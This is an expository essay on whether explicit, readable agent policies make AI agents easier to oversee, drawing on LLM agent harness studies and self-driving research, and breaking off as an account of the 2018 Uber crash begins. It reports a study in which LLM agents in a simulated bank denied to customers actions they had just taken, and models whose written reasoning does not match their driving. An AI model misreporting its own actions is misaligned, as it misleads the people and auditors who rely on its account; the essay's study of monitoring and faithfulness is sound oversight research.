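# Does making an agent's policy explicit make it easier to oversee?

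## What an explicit policy is and what overseers need from it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to its next action. Engineers can write that rule out, for instance as a flowchart or a program. They can also train a model on data until it acts well, and then the rule exists only as a very large set of numerical weights. Many agents now combine the two. For example, a retailer's refund assistant may follow a fixed sequence of steps and use a language model to make the judgement in one of them.

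An explicit policy is one that its makers have at least partly written in a form people can read and check. The people responsible for an agent have good reason to prefer such a policy, but being able to read it is not the same as being able to oversee the agent. Most of the evidence on how the two relate comes from self-driving cars and from recent experiments on agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating networks behind chatbots.

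### Where an LLM agent's policy sits

The usual definition of a policy comes from the theory of decisions under partial information. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) defines a policy as a map from an agent's history, meaning the sequence of its past actions and observations, to a probability distribution over actions. The same history can lead to different actions on different runs, so even an overseer who knows the policy exactly knows only the probability of each action.

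For an LLM agent they split the map into three pieces. A serialiser φ turns the history into text, typically a system prompt (the standing instructions) followed by a transcript. The model *q* then samples a continuation *y* of that text. Finally a parser ψ extracts an action from *y*, or reports that it found none. Together:

π(a | h) = Pr[ψ(y) = a], with y drawn from q(· | φ(h))

Only *q* is the trained network. Editing the system prompt changes φ, and changing the accepted format for tool calls changes ψ. Either edit can change the agent's policy without changing the weights. Chattopadhayay and Halder also point out that two histories can carry the same information in different words or a different order, and the model may respond differently to each. Anyone predicting the agent's behavior from a summary of its situation is therefore missing part of the input.

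Engineers call everything around the model the harness, or scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) uses the term to cover the system prompt, the tools, the way tool output returns to the model, and the trimming of long conversations. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) define it more formally as three procedures for building the model's context, executing its actions, and deciding when to stop. They tested five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, for a total of 8,025 runs. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores.

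Other estimates of the scaffold's effect vary widely. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, attributed 1.5% of the explained variance to the scaffold and 41.4% to the model's reasoning ability, but they compared only two scaffolds, both ordinary tool-calling loops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under one scaffold and 34% under another. Public scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so the gap can't be attributed to any one difference.

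The share probably depends on how much the harnesses differ, and no general figure exists. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, equates an LLM agent's policy with the model's parameters. That definition may suit research on training, but it is too narrow for oversight, because the agent's actions also depend on its harness, which an auditor who examines only the model would miss.

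### The forms an explicit policy can take

The table lists the main forms of explicit policy. The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one because nearly every form has gaps that a learned model can fill.

| Form | What it fixes | What it can leave to a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline: separately specified parts in a chain | The division of labour, and the format of what passes between parts | The work inside each part, such as recognising a cyclist |
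| Rule set: if–then statements | The response to each condition that the rules name | Deciding whether a condition holds; every case outside the rules |
| State machine: named states and permitted transitions | Which state may follow which | The work within a state; often the choice among permitted transitions |
| Workflow graph: steps joined by links that carry data or control | Order, branches, parallel work and hand-offs | The content of each step |
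| Behaviour tree: conditions and actions that a controller re-checks from the top at short intervals | Priorities among actions, and the fallback when one fails | The individual conditions and actions |
| Program: ordinary code | Every branch that the code itself computes | The result of any model call inside the code |
| Written plan: a list of intended steps, often by the model itself | Nothing, unless other code holds the agent to it | Everything, including whether to follow the plan |

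The forms overlap in practice. A workflow graph is usually a program underneath. A state machine for an LLM agent may have states as broad as "planning", "executing", "waiting for a human" and "done", the ones in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), where "executing" could cover almost anything. Code has an advantage because a computer can run it and people can inspect its intermediate results, but *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the model's internal reasoning stays outside the code.

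Some older systems had no such gap. DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum, Lederberg and Djerassi developed in 1965, inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra. It used explicit rules to generate candidate structures, match them against the spectrum and eliminate those that didn't fit. According to Ríos-García and colleagues, a chemist could inspect every step.

Developers of commercial LLM agents tend to fix the sequence of steps but let the model work out how to complete each one. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use between April and November 2025, and found predefined workflows in 16 of the cases. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks, but the model completes each subtask without a script. Anthropic's *Common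 workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) recommends much the same approach, with a set flow, checkpoints and boundaries, while the agent still reasons and picks tools within the steps.

Oversight also depends on when the structure is created. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) distinguishes templates that developers fix before deployment, plans that a system generates for one run, and structures that it edits during the run. Overseers can study a template for weeks, but they have at most the time between a plan's generation and its execution to review it. If the agent can edit its structure during the run, the version they approved may no longer match what is running.

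A formal policy may not have been written by a person. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the agent's own model compiles the state machine from a written brief, and any errors it makes are carried into the machine uncorrected. Code may then enforce the structure by blocking violations, or it may only show the structure to the model, which is much weaker.

### Driving, from one small network to mixed designs

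Self-driving research has had both kinds of policy for decades. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described an end-to-end system, meaning one trained as a whole from input to action. A small neural network took images from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a steering direction. After training on simulated roads, it followed real ones under certain conditions. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the network's layout as a 30-by-32 grid of camera inputs, an 8-by-32 grid of range inputs, 29 hidden units and 46 outputs. Modular systems came to dominate, however. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a modular pipeline in which sensors collect data, a localisation layer places the car on a map, and perception software detects the objects around it. A prediction module forecasts how those objects will move, a planner chooses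 a path, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can inspect what passes between the parts, such as the box around a cyclist or the cyclist's forecast path.

Many developers have since moved back towards learning the whole task. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network from camera to controls. Other designs keep separate perception, prediction and planning components but train them jointly, so that an error in the final plan also adjusts the perception component. Kapse describes hybrids that pair learned processing of sensor data with deliberate, map-based planning. Engineers still dispute which arrangement drives better. Because of these mixed designs, overseers cannot tell whether a system has readable intermediate outputs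 just from knowing whether it was trained as one piece. A jointly trained car can display every object it has detected, but the display alone does not show how the planner uses those detections.

### Four oversight tasks and three properties

Oversight includes predicting what an agent will do in a situation it has not yet met, noticing errors while it runs and stopping them before they do harm, and diagnosing which step caused a failure. It also includes justifying deployment beforehand, by giving good reasons to believe that the agent is safe enough for a stated use. A written structure may help with one of these jobs and not the others. For example, if an agent makes a mistaken payment, a detailed log helps an investigator find the cause but cannot undo the payment.

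How much it helps depends on its readability, its fidelity and its coverage.

A policy is readable if overseers can easily work out the consequences of what is written. A tidy diagram can look more readable than it is. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 861 reports from developers using 13 agent frameworks and classed 783 of them as workflow bugs. About a quarter of these bugs were visible in the shape of the workflow graph. In one incident, a verification step always returned control to the analysis step before it, and the resulting loop cost $47,000. The other three quarters depended on details that boxes and arrows omit, such as what happens when two steps write to the same variable at once. Software can read such details more reliably than overseers can. The team built an analyser that adds them to the graph, and it found bugs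 with 91% precision and 84% recall on a set of 135 buggy workflows and their fixes. All these figures concern faults in the workflow itself, because the study excluded reports about the quality of the model's output.

Fidelity is how closely the agent's behaviour follows from the structure or plan that overseers see. An agent's account of its actions can also differ from what it did. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four LLMs through 3,120 episodes in a simulated bank and found rule violations in 287. In 26% of those, the agent told the customer that it had not taken the action it had just taken. In some replies, the model listed the action first and corrected its date calculation afterwards, in the message. An auditor reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The 26% is approximate, because LLM judges did the labelling and a scripted follow-up from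 the customer may have prompted the denial.

Overseers can also get a readable description of an agent's behaviour without anyone writing out its policy. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's recorded behaviour into a small number of symbolic states and counts how often each follows another. In a household example, 31 of 184 recorded transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, or about 17%. A monitor uses these counts to estimate the chance that a run will stay safe, and intervenes when the estimate falls too low. In tests on household agents, interventions that re-prompted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the agents kept 80% of their baseline task completion. The method doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. Overseers can therefore predict behaviour and stop errors without an explicit policy, although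 the description's accuracy depends on how well the recorded runs represent future ones.

Coverage is the share of consequential decisions that the structure fixes. A rough proxy is how often the agent calls a model. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, built a player for a noisy version of the game Battleship. The player uses ordinary code to track likely ship positions and plan shots, and its fullest version called an LLM on only 4.3% of turns. But counting calls treats all decisions as equally important, and a single call may make the only decision that matters.

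The tasks depend on these properties to different degrees. Prediction needs all three, because the overseer has to understand the structure, the agent has to follow it, and the structure has to settle the decision in question. Stopping an error depends most on coverage, because a check can catch only departures from something the structure specifies. Diagnosis is possible with low coverage if the structure at least isolates the model's contribution and the record of the run is faithful. For justification, a proof about a diagram applies to the agent only where the agent cannot depart from the diagram, and only to decisions that the diagram fixes. The people who rely on the proof must also be able to read what it covers.

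### A refund agent

Suppose a retailer's agent has four states: identify the customer, judge eligibility, approve, and pay. Code lets the agent enter "pay" only from "approve", and "approve" only after a verdict of "eligible". An engineer can then prove, without running the agent, that it cannot pay before it approves, whatever text the model produces.

However, a single model call determines eligibility from the order, the refund policy and the customer's message. Suppose the call is wrong 5% of the time for both eligible and ineligible customers. If 2,000 of 10,000 requests are ineligible, the agent pays 100 refunds it should refuse and refuses 400 it should pay. Each of the 100 wrong refunds passes through the same four states in the same order as a proper one, so a monitor that checks for illegal transitions correctly raises no alert.

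The diagram does not even reveal how common wrong payments are. If *p* is the error rate of the call and *s* the share of requests that are ineligible, the wrong share of all payments is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − s))

With the numbers above, that is 100 out of 7,700, or 1.3%. With the same model and machine, it would be 5% if half of all requests were ineligible.

An error rate of 5% is plausible. Liu, Sun and Wang (2026), in *WenSight-Decision-1 for Direct Decisions under E-commerce Rules*, fine-tuned a small model for such judgements. Its accuracy on a task that includes refund approval rose from 54% to 88%, so it still got about one case in eight wrong. The developers used their own synthetic cases, and larger models may do better. In Huyut's simulated bank, models also handled order better than judgement. They almost never broke rules about the sequence of steps, with no violations in the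 fixed pipeline and 5 in 144 episodes when the model had to search for the rules. But they correctly handled only 67% to 71% of cases involving the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a credit agreement and its exception for mortgages, in every harness including the pipeline. Huyut tested moderate-size models with their reasoning mode off, so stronger ones may count days better.

The four-state machine still helps overseers in some ways. After a wrong refund, investigators can go straight to the eligibility call and replay it with its recorded inputs, once they have confirmed the customer's identity. Those who must justify deployment can prove that the steps run in the required order, and separately measure the eligibility call's error rate on cases with known answers. But the machine does not help overseers predict which ineligible customer will get a refund, or notice when one does.

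The retailer can narrow that gap by moving parts of the judgement into code. *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists eight rules for a refund agent, including one to refund exactly the authorised amount, which code can check with a simple comparison. In *LedgerAgent* (2026), an agent proposed sending a refund to a card on the customer's profile. The card passed the general check for a valid payment method, but a separate check compared it with the order's payment history and blocked the refund because the customer had paid by gift card. Such checks raise coverage, but a model or a person would still have to judge whether a customer's photograph shows real damage.

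Suppose the retailer shows the diagram to the managers who supervise the agent. Oversight improves if they forecast its verdicts on new requests more accurately than before, catch more wrong refunds without more false alarms, or trace failures to the right step more often. It also improves if their confidence comes to match the measured error rate, which may mean less confidence, since the diagram shows how much depends on one call. If the managers only feel surer of the agent, and their forecasts, catches and diagnoses are no better than before, oversight has not improved, and their added confidence does harm if they then check fewer refunds by hand.

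## What separate modules cost a driving system

Overseers can inspect what passes between the parts of a modular car, but critics say modular cars drive worse because each hand-off discards information that the planner may need. Defenders reply that modules greatly reduce the amount of data needed to show that a car is safe.

### The argument that modules need less data

The best-known mathematical case for modules comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) compares modular and end-to-end designs by their sample complexity, the number of examples engineers need to reach a given failure rate with a given confidence.

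Suppose a car is allowed to fail in at most a fraction ε of situations. Even once the car is trained, engineers have to tell whether it fails at rate ε or 2ε. At 2ε, they should expect one failure in every 1/(2ε) examples, so with far fewer examples they would probably see no failures at either rate. Testing an end-to-end system therefore takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

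With modules, they argue, engineers can combine several modest tests into one strong guarantee. Take the part of the car that prevents collisions with other vehicles. It fails when a vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it:

P(failure) = P(danger) × P(miss | danger)

They then assume that the detector misses dangerous vehicles no more often than it misses vehicles in general. Dangerous vehicles are close, which makes them easier to detect, and a rare type of vehicle is more likely to be at the roadside than directly ahead. Under this assumption, the failure rate is at most P(danger) × P(miss), and engineers can estimate both probabilities from ordinary driving data.

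A radar that detects vehicles separately from the camera adds another event that must occur before a collision. In general, suppose that T events must all happen for the part to fail, and that each is at most *c* times as likely when the earlier ones have happened as it is overall. Then

P(failure) ≤ c^T × P(event 1) × … × P(event T)

With three events at one in a million each and *c* = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. If an event never occurs in *m* examples, its probability is at most 4 ln(1/δ)/*m* with confidence 1 − δ. So about 23 million examples with none of the three events would bound all three probabilities at one in a million, with 99% confidence. Establishing the 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ bound by testing the whole part directly would take around 10¹⁸ examples.

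The weak point is the assumption that *c* is 1.1. Heavy snow might defeat the camera and the radar together, and if one always fails when the other does, *c* is a million. Engineers could check *c* by collecting cases in which the radar has failed and counting how often the camera fails too. They would need at least a million such cases, which means a trillion examples if the radar fails once in a million. In practice, they have to estimate *c* by reasoning about how the sensors work.

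The bound for the whole car has a different weakness. It is twice the sum of the modules' failure rates, plus the probability that the car fails even though every module works properly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this last term is close to zero, and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of what it covers. But it also covers interface errors, which are failures caused by what one part passes or fails to pass to another, even when each works as specified. If these occurred once in ten million trips, a module failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ would hardly matter. Only tests of the whole car could measure how often they occur.

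Later theory on learning in steps gives modules qualified support, though it concerns models that apply the same function repeatedly, as a language model does when it generates text, rather than driving systems. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps if the training data show every intermediate step, but can grow in proportion to it if they show only the final answer. However, *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) gives a case where every candidate function produces the same final answer, so learning the end-to-end task needs no data, while learning the individual step still does. Labels for intermediate steps also cost money, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua concede that end-to-end training does not need them.

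### What gets lost between modules

An interface passes on only what its designers thought to include. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) compares two scenes. In one, school has just let out, a school bus is waiting, and children may cross from between parked cars. In the other, traffic has backed up in the right-hand lane of a highway. Perception software marks similar free space ahead of the car in both. A planner that receives only the free space receives no information that would make it slow down near the school. Engineers could add a field for nearby children, but they would have to think of every such field in advance.

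Another problem with training modules separately is that each one learns to do well on its own test. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that benchmarks for forecasting how road users will move usually assume perfect detections as input and ignore how the planner will use the forecast. A forecaster can therefore improve on its benchmark without making the car drive better.

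Critics also argue that errors compound. Suppose a car has five stages (localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control) and each is right 99% of the time. The chance that all five are right is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. This assumes that the errors are independent and that every error matters.

In reality the errors are not independent, since a blurred image can cause both a missed cyclist and a bad forecast. All five stages would be right 99% of the time if they only ever failed together, and 95% of the time if they never did. So correlation alone can raise the figure that independence gives, but can lower it by only about 0.1 percentage points. A bigger concern is that a forecaster with 99% accuracy on perfect detections may do worse on a real detector's output, which could bring the true figure below 95%.

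Not every error matters. A car that made ten decisions a second and got 5% of them dangerously wrong would make a dangerous mistake every two seconds, but most perception errors have no effect on the path or disappear in the next camera frame. Some researchers therefore weight each perception error by how much it changes the plan, so missing a cyclist directly ahead counts far more than missing a parked car two streets away. In its 2016 argument, Mobileye similarly counted only missed vehicles in dangerous positions.

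An experiment in *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that more accurate facts about a scene produced better driving. It used an end-to-end planner called Drive-JEPA, with its weights unchanged. A separate vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, listed facts about each scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Ordinary code then removed any candidate path that contradicted those facts, which raised the driving score by 2.4 points. Further training made the facts about lights, stop lines and distant vehicles more accurate, but the gain fell to 1.2 points. The drop may be noise, since the 95% interval around the first gain ran from 0.1 to 4.7.

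### Scores on recorded drives

Researchers have tested these arguments mainly on benchmarks made from recordings of real drives. In 2023 the evidence seemed to favour hand-written planning. Dauner, Hallgarten, Geiger and Chitta showed that a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed beat learned planners in simulations on nuPlan, a large collection of such recordings. PDM-Closed generates several paths by rule, scores them and picks the best. It works from exact data on the road and the surrounding traffic instead of camera images, so its success was evidence about the planning module, but little evidence of how that module would perform with input from a real perception module.

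UniAD, also from 2023, popularised training separate parts jointly as a compromise. PARA-Drive, from 2024, arranged such parts in parallel instead of in a chain. In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues list scores for both on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan data. UniAD scored 83.4 out of 100 and PARA-Drive 84.0, while PDM-Closed, with its exact data, scored 89.1 and a human driver 94.8.

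Planners with no perception output have since overtaken them. DrivoR, Kirby and colleagues' planner, scored 93.7. It compresses the images from four cameras into 64 learned vectors, and one part of the network proposes paths from these while another scores them. Nothing in it outputs a list of objects. On a validation set, a version with 64 vectors scored 90.0, only slightly below the 90.2 of a version that kept all 16,000 or so image vectors. It seems an interface can be narrow without losing much if training determines what goes through it.

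Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) raised the score to 94.1 in *NTR* with a planner based on DrivoR. They found that when the vectors learn only from the planning task, many encode the same parts of the image. So during training they also made the network reconstruct hidden parts of the image from the vectors, with extra attention to road users, drivable areas and traffic signals. They removed the reconstruction component before use, so the finished planner has no readable perception output, although human categories helped to train it.

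Much else changed between 2023 and 2026, so these results don't prove that removing modules improves driving by ten points. DrivoR starts from an image network already trained on a large, general collection of pictures. When Kirby and colleagues started that network from random weights instead, DrivoR's validation score fell from 90.0 to 70.1. Readable quantities could also help performance. DrivoR scored 90.0 when it predicted six separate scores for each path, including safety and comfort, and 88.2 when it predicted a single overall score.

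On the second version of NAVSIM, which adds checks such as traffic lights and lane keeping, several planners have reached or passed the human reference score of 90.3. *OSWAM* (2026) equals it, the planner of Li and colleagues scores 90.9, and WA-JEPA scored 91.7 in a November 2026 test. A planner can pass the human score without being safer than a person. For example, SUV, another planner in Jain and colleagues' list, scores 91.0 overall but 99.1 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, where the human driver scores 100. Human drivers lose their points on progress and smoothness.

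Results differ on navhard, the benchmark's harder test, which also starts the car from simulated positions that the recorded driver never reached. In Jain and colleagues' list, PDM-Closed still has the highest score, at 56.6, against 56.3 for the best planner that uses cameras. The old rules remain competitive if perception is perfect, but it never is on a real road.

### Why recorded traffic misleads

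NAVSIM asks a planner for one path and then simulates four seconds of driving along it. Other vehicles move exactly as they did in the recording, whatever the car does, and the planner gets no chance to revise its path, as *S2Planner* (2026) explains. The score in the first version is

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

where NC is for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, and C for comfort. Because NC and DAC multiply the rest, a collision or an excursion off the road can wipe out the whole score. But the formula judges only four seconds, so it can't show whether small errors would accumulate until the car was somewhere its training never covered.

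A driving model can pass some of these benchmarks without seeing the road. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a driving model on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan. The version with cameras and written reasoning scored 92.4 in simulation, and the version with neither scored 92.5. The version without cameras had only the car's speed, recent movement and route, but over three seconds a car mostly continues what it was already doing. When Song and colleagues kept the cameras and reasoning but removed this information, the score fell to 79.2. NAVSIM is harder to pass this way, where a network given only the car's own motion and route command scores 65.6.

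Closed-loop tests address the problem by letting the planner drive. It chooses an action, the simulator renders what the cameras would now see, and the planner chooses again. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran seven planners on three such simulators, HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, which reconstruct real scenes in three dimensions. In AlpaSim, a drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres from its route, and otherwise earns credit for progress. The table shows the planners' results on NAVSIM, HUGSIM and AlpaSim. UniAD's NAVSIM score comes from Kirby and colleagues.

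| Planner | Design | NAVSIM v1 (0–100) | HUGSIM (0–1) | AlpaSim (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Perception, prediction and planning parts, trained together | 83.4 | 0.327 | 0.119 |
| AutoVLA | Language model that reasons in text before driving | 89.5 | 0.280 | 0.185 |
| DrivoR | No perception output | 93.7 | 0.322 | 0.349 |
| WA-JEPA | World model, which predicts how a scene will develop | 91.7 | 0.461 | 0.331 |
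| py123d_garage | End-to-end model, trained further in AlpaSim | 88.6 | 0.457 | 0.774 |
| openpilot | Commercial driver-assistance model with a rule-based speed layer | 82.0 | 0.182 | 0.377 |
| Lao Siji | openpilot, trained further in AlpaSim | 88.5 | 0.460 | 0.907 |

DrivoR leads UniAD by ten points on NAVSIM, but that lead vanishes on HUGSIM. Kirby and colleagues had earlier found a small lead for DrivoR on HUGSIM, 35.7 to 32.7 on a scale of 100, with UniAD ahead on the medium and hard scenarios and far behind on the extreme ones. On Odyssey, DrivoR stayed well ahead of UniAD, 24.4 to 4.6. On AlpaSim, the two planners that had trained in the simulator beat the rest by a wide margin. Gao and colleagues warn that unfamiliar images partly explain the other planners' scores, and they did not calculate a correlation between the benchmarks because they had so few models. They also developed Lao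 Siji on the same 433 AlpaSim scenes for which they report results, although it later ranked third in a public competition on scenes it had not seen.

More imitation of recorded drivers could even make the driving worse. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, a version trained longer on human recordings produced paths closer to the human ones than related versions did, but it also had the largest increase in collisions and road departures. Recordings don't show how to drive from positions the human driver never got into. Jain and colleagues measured the effect of this on Drive-JEPA, which failed a basic safety or legality check in 8.7% of real frames but in 28.6% of the simulated frames that followed from its own plans.

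Closed-loop scores also have problems. The other cars in AlpaSim still replay their recorded movements and do not react, so they can hit a car from behind if it stops correctly but sets off late. Bench2Drive, another popular closed-loop benchmark, runs in artificial towns in the CARLA simulator. Its success rate is the share of routes that a car completes in time without a violation, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), and its driving score combines the distance covered with penalties. Bench2Drive also reports comfort, but Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues found in *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) that across eight models the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still. Similarly, openpilot had the best collision score of the seven planners on HUGSIM because it often stalled.

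On this evidence, readable modules do not consistently lower a planner's performance. Planners without perception output score best on short recorded drives, but in closed-loop tests the training data and the simulator seem to affect performance more than whether a planner has readable parts.

### What the developers say

Tesla abandoned its modular design despite finding it easier to inspect. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in 2025 that the company had used explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He may have meant decisions such as how far a car may cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room, and how that changes with the speed of the oncoming traffic. A programmer would have to write rules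 for these trade-offs, but a network can learn them from human driving. The British company Wayve also trains a single network for the whole task, and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities.

In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye wanted each module to have a clear meaning, but were content for engineers to train it or write it by hand, whichever worked better. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, takes a mixed approach. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single network is easy to start with but inadequate for full autonomy at scale. He also said that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving, which is close to Elluswamy's point. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov noted that end-to-end describes a way of training, so engineers can train a system as a whole even if it has modules. Waymo prefers a few large components, and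 he said there was no consensus on whether one would be enough.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how its current model works. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data and is built for fast reactions. Another, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for instance, this component can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is clear. Both feed a third, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

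The components of Waymo's model pass each other embeddings and readable descriptions of the scene. Embeddings are long lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training, and people can't read them directly. The descriptions cover objects, their attributes and elements of the road map, and both people and ordinary software can read them. Training uses errors in the final output to adjust every component, passing the corrections back through the embeddings. Waymo uses the readable part to run simulations, to grade the driving, and to check the car's output while it drives, including in a separate layer that verifies each path. In principle, this design avoids much of the information loss between components while keeping something people can inspect. Waymo's account doesn't compare the same model with and without the readable part, so we don't know how much that part helps or hurts.

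Readable interfaces also help with maintenance. Ullrich and colleagues say that modular designs still predominate, and that fixed interfaces let engineers update one part without verifying the whole system again. They see this advantage shrinking as the car's predictions and its plan increasingly depend on each other. The resulting behaviour may then be unacceptable even if every value passed between the parts is acceptable.

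The companies may be exaggerating their differences. Understanding AI notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and suggests that Wayve and Tesla may play down how modular their systems are because investors like the idea of a single network.

### Whether a readable output shows what the planner used

If engineers know what was in a scene, they can check whether Waymo's model listed every object. This tests perception, but it doesn't show that the planner relied on the list, because the planner also receives the embeddings, which may represent the scene differently. Similarly, a written explanation of the car's driving may not reflect what the planner relied on.

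The best evidence comes from driving models that write out their reasoning before they choose a path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited that reasoning in four models and measured how far the path moved. One kind of edit changed "nudge left due to the stopped truck" to "nudge right". They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning, then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. In AutoVLA and ORION, edits that changed the meaning moved the path about 3% as much as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved it about 16% as much. So the path in these two models depended more on the presence of reasoning text than on its meaning.

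A newer model, Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, responded more to meaning. The same kinds of edit moved its path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, so even a small percentage can matter. The most effective edit shifted the end of the path about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, enough to put a car partly in the next lane.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited reasoning described the path correctly. When AutoVLA's reasoning gave a left or right direction, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its reasoning in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. Part of that mismatch may arise because they measured direction by where the path ended. A car that nudges right around a truck on a road that bends left could finish on the left.

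AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but changing the text had little effect on the path. This is probably because both follow from the same images and motion data, so they agree without one causing the other. Such text could still help a passenger predict the next manoeuvre. It is much less useful to an investigator who wants to know what caused the manoeuvre, or to an engineer who hopes to correct the car's driving by correcting its reasoning.

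The text also had little influence in other experiments. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave models contradictory reasons for the same scene, such as to brake hard, to turn and to accelerate. The paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either camera images or the car's recent motion. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in their model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and its score in simulation fell from 92.4 to 92.2. This is weak evidence, because a blind model did just as well on the same benchmark, so the reasoning had little to contribute. In a more telling test, they mirrored the car's recorded movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but didn't change the images. In every sample they inspected, the model reasoned correctly from the images and then drove the other way.

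Developers can avoid the doubt by making ordinary code act on the readable output. Jain and colleagues compared this with feeding the output to learned components. Driving did not improve when they gave their sheet of facts to two such components. One of these, which re-ranked the candidate paths, did respond to the facts, since removing them changed its choice in more than a third of frames. But only about half of the paths it chose were consistent with the facts, and nobody could tell which fact had caused which change. When code used the same facts to reject paths, every intervention came with a named reason.

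The code changed the path in 1,221 frames, but the simulator confirmed the fact named as the reason in only 40% of them. The vision-language model missed about a third of the red lights in real images, and the code does not intervene when a light is missed. Jain and colleagues ran a control that switched to the planner's next-best path in the same frames without consulting any facts. The fact check beat this control by 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so some or all of the benefit may have come from changing the path. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the margin was 3.6 points and clearly above zero. The code made each decision traceable, but its value for driving depended on perception, which was not yet good enough.

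In Lao Siji, the same arrangement has a more reliable input. Its network estimates the position and speed of the vehicle ahead, and a rule uses the estimate to limit the car's speed. When Gao and colleagues removed the limit, collisions with vehicles in front rose from 15 to 76 in the 433 scenes. None of their changes to the final training had a comparable effect, but they never trained the network to brake, so a learned alternative might also have worked. The rule also accounted for Lao Siji's lead over its closest rival, which has no such estimate for a rule to use. Here a readable output improved both the driving and the oversight, but the rule covers only the vehicle ahead. Across three training runs, Lao Siji still caused ten front collisions in left turns, and nine were with crossing or oncoming traffic, which the rule is not designed to prevent.

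## What crash investigations and recalls reveal

Researchers can use simulators to measure how often a modular car fails, but they need real failures to learn whether its readable outputs help people work out what went wrong. Two crashes left unusually detailed public records on this question. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Recalls cover more failures, but in much less detail. A company that recalls its vehicles in the United States files a public report on the defect with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

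### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car, driving itself with an operator behind the wheel, hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

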